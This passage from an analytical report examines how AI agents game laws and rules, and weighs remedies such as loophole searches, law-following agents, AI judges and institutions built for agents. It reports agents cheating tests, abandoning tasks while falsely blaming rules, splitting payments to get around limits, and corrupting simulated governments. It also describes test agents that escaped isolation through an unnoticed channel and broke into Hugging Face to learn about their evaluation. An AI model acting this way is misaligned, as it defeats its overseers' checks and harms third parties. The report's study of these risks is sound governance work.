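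Searching for loopholes before enactment could have a large benefit even if the search misses many of them. In the earlier example, where new laws add 20 loopholes a year, 60 are open at any time. If the search caught 80% of the new ones, 12 would be open. Older laws would need a separate search, and each loophole found in them would still need an ordinary amendment.

Evidence that models could find loopholes in a bill is encouraging but indirect. In SocioHack, a small model found about 60% of the loopholes planted in fictional rules, which it could not have read about, but the loopholes were of familiar kinds. Officials could measure how many flaws a model misses by having lawyers hide some in copies of the bill, as Legal Zero-Days did with existing statutes.

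Most of the cost would be lawyers' time. If a search produced 200 candidate loopholes, 20 of them real, and a model screened them with o3's error rates on Shelter Check, about 79 would reach the lawyers, 60 of them false alarms. At two hours each and $1,000 an hour, the checking would cost about $160,000. Liberty Global's disputed refund was nearly $110 million, so a finance ministry could easily pay for the search out of the revenue it protects. An agency that writes consumer rules gets no such return and would need public money. A levy on the regulated industry would also work, but it would give the industry some influence over how thoroughly the agency searches for loopholes.

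Until drafters fix the gaps, the findings also show how to game the law. A tax adviser on the review team could take them to clients, and a legislator could quietly leave one gap open for a donor. Keeping the findings secret would help only a little, since outsiders can run similar models on any published bill. Publishing them after the vote would show which warnings the legislature ignored, but would also reveal the gaps that remain. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of unrepaired gaps immediately and the details after a fixed delay.

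A clean search result could become a proxy for a sound law. A lobbyist could try hundreds of wordings of a favoured clause on the available models and submit one that none of them flags. Officials would therefore need some private models or human reviewers whose reactions lobbyists cannot test in advance.

A legislature could let an agency issue provisional patches for loopholes that get through, with each patch expiring after a year unless the legislature confirms it. The public would comment after a patch takes effect, so the comment process wouldn't delay it. Companies could abuse this power by demanding urgent patches that mainly hurt their rivals. Hasty patches may also ban only the visible form of an exploit, as many of the patches in SocioHack did.

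### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Developers could instead give agents the restraint that the gaming argument assumes they lack. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that rigorously meet them, at least in high-stakes settings. Such agents would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

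The proposal extends an old assumption of agency law, that human agents must obey the law whatever their employers want. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this duty stops employers from profiting by passing harm on to others. An AI agent that is loyal but has no such duty removes that safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments using them, because officials are often immune from lawsuits. A human official might also refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, while an AI henchman would obey it.

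Earlier scholars assumed that someone would first have to translate the law into code. Language models have made that less necessary. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no grade above a B on law school exams in 2022, while o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But an agent can understand a law without following it. Putting the relevant articles of EU law into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions barely changed its conduct.

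Refusing illegal acts also does little to prevent gaming, because using a loophole is usually legal. An agent that obeyed the letter of every statute could still be an excellent designer of tax shelters. Much therefore depends on whether the agent should follow a law's text or its purpose, a question the workshop left open. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also treats obedience to both letter and spirit as an open research question.

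An agent that followed a law's purpose could be stricter than the courts. It might have refused to help design the Rio music player, which a federal appeals court found lawful even though it defeated the purpose of the Audio Home Recording Act. The workshop also discussed agents that predict how a court would rule. Those agents would be no stricter than the courts, but they would accept every loophole that courts accept.

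Strict obedience causes problems even where the law is clear. People resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and legislators may have written some rules expecting only occasional enforcement. The workshop's participants also worried about discrimination. If a model learned that men commit more violent crime, it might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman.

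A commenter on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early forum version of the proposal, objected that an AI following human preferences would obey good laws anyway. That might be true of an agent that weighed everyone's preferences. But commercial agents work for particular customers, and a taxpayer's preferences about a tax bill differ from the public's.

The proposal would keep owner liability. Some workshop participants doubted that such liability would be enough alone, partly because insurance seems not to have improved companies' cybersecurity. Others feared that treating agents as legal actors would draw attention away from developers. Another group argued that a court could not fairly judge an agent that had duties but no right to counsel or appeal.

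Users could get around a law-following agent by giving it false facts or by splitting an illegal job into steps that each look innocent. A regulator would need some test of whether an agent is law-following enough, and developers could game the requirement by training for that test. The 2026 proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues list leaked questions and other forms of gaming among the things to check before trusting a benchmark.

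### Microsoft's rule that a model should fail

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, deals with workarounds more directly. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

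*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes supporting provisions that require models to stay within the bounds operators set, keep their reasoning visible, and not expand their own goals. If a model delegates work to another agent, that agent must observe limits at least as strict as the model's own. This last provision addresses a known weakness. In MAC-Bench, GPT-4o complied with policy much less when it worked in a hierarchy of agents.

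Allowing agents to fail could remove some of the pressure to game rules. Agents often cheat when no honest solution can pass the tests, and under this rule the right response is to stop and say so. But training would have to reward an honest report of failure more than an attempted shortcut. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point, an undetected shortcut also earns 1, and a detected shortcut earns 0. If graders catch 70% of shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.3 points on average, so an honest report of failure must earn more than that.

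Rewarding honest failure gives agents a new way to game the grader. If success earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0.4, an agent with a 10% chance of solving a hard task gains an average of only 0.06 by trying instead of giving up, compared with 0.1 when failure earned nothing. If training also penalises long attempts, the agent may learn to give up early and claim that a rule stopped it. Training would need to include tasks that look impossible but aren't, and penalise agents that abandon them.

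Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. *SpecEval* (2025) offers a rough guide from other developers' codes. It audited 16 models from six companies against their developers' published rules. The highest average compliance rates were 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79% for GPT-4.1. Both models are old, but the scores show that a written code does not by itself guarantee the behaviour it describes.

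The rule that an agent must stay within its operator's bounds would not help if the operator wanted the agent to exploit a loophole. The rule therefore protects a company from its own agent better than it protects a tax authority from a company that uses an agent to exploit tax loopholes.

### Broad standards and the speed of judgement

Legislatures could also write fewer precise rules and more standards that officials apply according to their purpose, as tax law already does with anti-avoidance doctrines. This reduces the gap between a rule's words and its purpose. But human judges are too slow to review thousands of small automated transactions a day.

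AI models could make the first decision. In research discussed at the 2025 workshop, models' views of what is reasonable closely resembled people's. When deciding whether skipping a precaution was negligent, both models and human jurors give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, which many legal scholars consider a mistake. Other studies found cases where models and people disagreed, sometimes depending on the model.

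It would be dangerous to judge AI agents' conduct by what is customary. If thousands of copies of one agent skip the same safety check, skipping it becomes common, and a judge who relies on custom may then find it reasonable, even if no agent argued for the lower standard or intended it.

One proposal compares injury rates instead of relying on custom. An AI would be considered unreasonable if it caused injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same type of conduct. A company could game this proxy by giving the AI additional harmless work. If an agent injures five people in 1,000 difficult jobs, its rate is 0.5%. Adding 9,000 harmless jobs of the same official type would lower the rate to 0.05% without making the difficult jobs any safer.

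An agent could also game an AI judge directly. If a company can consult the judge without limit, its agent can rewrite a scheme until the judge approves. Charging for rulings or limiting their number would slow this down. Using several judges would help less if they run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

Human judges could keep some control over an AI's decisions by reviewing a random sample of them. Suppose an AI approves 10,000 small refunds and people check 200. If 5% of the approvals went to claims that gamed the rules, the sample should contain about ten of them, enough to reveal the problem. If only 0.1% did, the sample has about an 82% chance of containing none. Random checks are therefore suited to common, low-value gaming, but a person needs to examine every large or unusual claim.

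Some standards may remain hard for any system to apply. The law of war requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against "military advantage", which some experts say nobody can reduce to an abstract calculation. An AI can still give an answer, but there may be no agreed way to check whether it is right.

### Blocking the act

Software can sometimes avoid the need for judgement by making a forbidden act impossible. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that properly working machines are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". A program separate from the agent checks each action the agent proposes against fixed conditions, and either carries it out or refuses. This works whether or not the agent fears punishment, and does not depend on catching the agent afterwards.

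Blocking forbidden acts works well when someone can specify them. It kept the trading agents' unlawful orders out of ReguSim's simulated market and kept ambiguous clauses from affecting τ²-bench's retail results.

Software that blocks prohibited actions enforces a rule that only approximates its purpose, so the rule's flaws remain. If a company's software refuses refunds above $500, an agent can make two payments of $400. If the company adds a limit per customer, the agent might spread the payments across a family's accounts. A customer who is owed $600 cannot get it unless a person can authorise an exception, and agents may learn which stories persuade that person. Agents can also learn something about where the limit is from each refusal, so the software should record refused attempts and pass repeated ones to a supervisor.

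Barriers can also have gaps that their designers never noticed. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel that the designers did not know about and had not blocked, and they used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about their evaluation.

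### Institutions designed for agents

Törnberg concludes more broadly that aligning individual models will not be enough if the rules governing their interaction are poor. The paper proposes seven principles for institutions of agents and applies them to scientific publishing. Two of the principles are harder to game than the other five: judging whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important, and continuing to test and revise the rules.

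| Proposed rule | What it should achieve | How participants could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Reviewing grows along with submissions | Superficial reviews, or operators who approve one another's |
| Editors gain authority from their past performance | Competent decisions that others can challenge | Playing safe to protect a record, or shutting out newcomers |
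| Reviewers come from different operators and models and judge independently | Fewer shared errors | One operator posing as several |
| Replications and corrections earn rewards | Mistakes come to light | Pointless challenges made for the reward |
| People set research goals and reward verified progress | Research serves human purposes | Work that improves the measure and little else |

The first rule would address arXiv's problem better than a per-person limit. If each submission required three reviews, the 40,363 papers submitted in September 2026 would have come with about 121,000 reviews. Those reviews might not be trustworthy. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, but agents could game that step too.

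Törnberg acknowledges most of these weaknesses and treats the principles as hypotheses. He proposes testing them by running populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources under different rules. Researchers could plant errors in manuscripts and count how many each population catches. They would separately measure whether agents obey the limits humans set, since an institution might produce better science while its agents coordinate in forbidden ways. Törnberg has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, to show how this could work, but has not yet published any comparison.

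### Three simulated governments

An experiment on corruption in simulated governments has already tested some effects of institutions. In S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank. The researchers used three templates, which they stress do not represent real countries:

- "Communist": 21 institutions, with power concentrated in a party leadership and a central planning authority.
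- "Socialist": 23 institutions, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and bodies representing workers.
- "US federal": 28 institutions, with separate branches of government, independent regulators and an audit office.

The study tested six models, with 8 to 12 runs for each combination of model and government. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read the transcripts in 28,112 segments. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment contained clear abuse. The bracketed figures in the table show the share of runs with severe corruption, such as bribery or theft.

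| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% (50%) | 30% (10%) | 75% (17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% (10%) | 10% (0%) | 80% (40%) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% (60%) | 70% (30%) | 90% (50%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% (70%) | 100% (80%) | 90% (70%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% (80%) | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government mattered more than the model, except where very capable models under weak constraints failed everywhere. The form of government did matter more for the two commercial models. Their average failure rate was 20% under the socialist template and 78% under the federal one, a much larger gap than the one between the models. Across all six models, however, the model mattered more, with average failure rates ranging from 43% to 100% by model and from 68%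 to 89% by government. This is partly because the form of government can make little difference when failure rates are near 100%.

The exception for very capable models fits the data poorly. Qwen3.5-4B, the model that failed in every run, is small, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B had less severe corruption under two of the governments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than either, had the lowest average failure rate. Within the Qwen family, the two larger models did worse than the two smaller ones, but this is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

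It is also unclear which feature of a government caused the difference. The researchers credit the socialist template's distributed oversight, but the federal template has separate branches and an audit office, and Claude did worst under it. The federal government also has the most institutions, which may make at least one abuse more likely. Removing the political labels left the pattern for GPT-5 mini broadly the same, so the labels alone did not cause it.

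The judge may sometimes have attributed events in the story to agents that did not cause them. One example of corruption in its instructions is smugglers bribing transport officers, which could happen without any action by an agent playing a ministry. Human reviewers checked 200 segments and agreed with 82% of the judge's positive findings. The experiment also mostly measured breaches such as bribery, so it does not show which governments resist gaming that stays within the law.

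The study describes safeguards such as a charter against bribery and switches that disable private messages or transfers of money. Its results do not show how much each one helps, because the researchers had not yet run the planned comparisons. They could next apply Törnberg's matched design, keeping the same 23 institutions and changing only whether agents can message privately, so that they could attribute a change in corruption to that rule. Agents that recognised the test might still behave better in it than in a real ministry.

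### Adapting governance or replacing it

Loophole searches, faster amendments and broader standards adapt existing governance, in that legislatures, agencies and courts keep their roles and the law still applies to people and companies. These reforms would also limit rule-gaming by human tax advisers, so they would be worth having even if agents gamed rules no more than people do. AI judges would be a larger change, though allowing appeals to a human court would make it smaller.

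Requiring AI agents to follow the law would leave existing laws in place but extend the duty to obey them to agents. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this change to the invention of corporate personhood. A company can adopt much of the idea voluntarily, as Microsoft does in its draft, but imposing legal duties on agents would require new legislation and new procedures for judging whether agents comply.

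Technical blocks prevent violations instead of punishing them, so there is no longer an official who might overlook a harmless one. Törnberg's institutions go furthest, because agents do the reviewing and editing that people used to do. People still choose the goals, and an identifiable person or organisation is accountable for each agent.

The case for replacement is strongest where agents act too quickly or in too great a volume for people to judge, as with small refunds or machine-written papers. National tax law changes slowly and involves large sums, so better drafting and better-equipped courts seem a more sensible start. Kolt warns that expecting the legal order to adapt by itself would be naive. Even the modest reforms need a legislature to fund the search for gaps and then close those it finds.
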